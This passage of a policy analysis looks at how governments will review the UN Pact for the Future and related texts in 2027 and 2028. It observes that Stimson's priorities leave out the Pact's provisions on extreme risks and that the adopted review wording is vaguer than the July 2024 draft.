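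Stimson's choice of priorities is more informative. Stimson proposes ten "flagship commitments" on which governments could show results by 2028, chosen partly because they already have momentum. The list includes the AI panel and dialogue, which Stimson places under Action 30, on science and human rights, but leaves out Actions 25 to 27, 54 and 56. Even some of the Pact's strongest supporters seem not to expect its other provisions on extreme risks to be among its main achievements.

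Governments will make their own assessments at three meetings.

| Text | When governments will review it | What they have agreed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | During the 82nd session, planned for 2027 | Progress against its objectives, using a report by the Secretary-General |
| Pact for the Future | Start of the 83rd session, September 2028 | "Overall implementation" |
| Declaration on Future Generations | During the 83rd session, planned for 2028 | Its implementation, using a report by the Secretary-General |

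The terms for reviewing the Pact itself are the vaguest. Under the United Nations draft of July 2024, leaders would have reviewed progress on "the actions in this Pact and its Annexes", so someone would have had to report what had happened on Action 54(a). Under the adopted wording, leaders can cite good results on youth or finance and leave out global shocks. They also wrote that they were confident of being "well on course" by the time of the review.

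In the 2026 resolution, governments set themselves a better standard by committing to review mandates for their outcomes and impact as well as their activities. If they apply it to the Pact in 2028, they will need to show that the UN could act faster or more effectively in the next crisis than it did in 2020 or 2022, and an internal task team and an unpublished paper will not count as a stronger response to global shocks.
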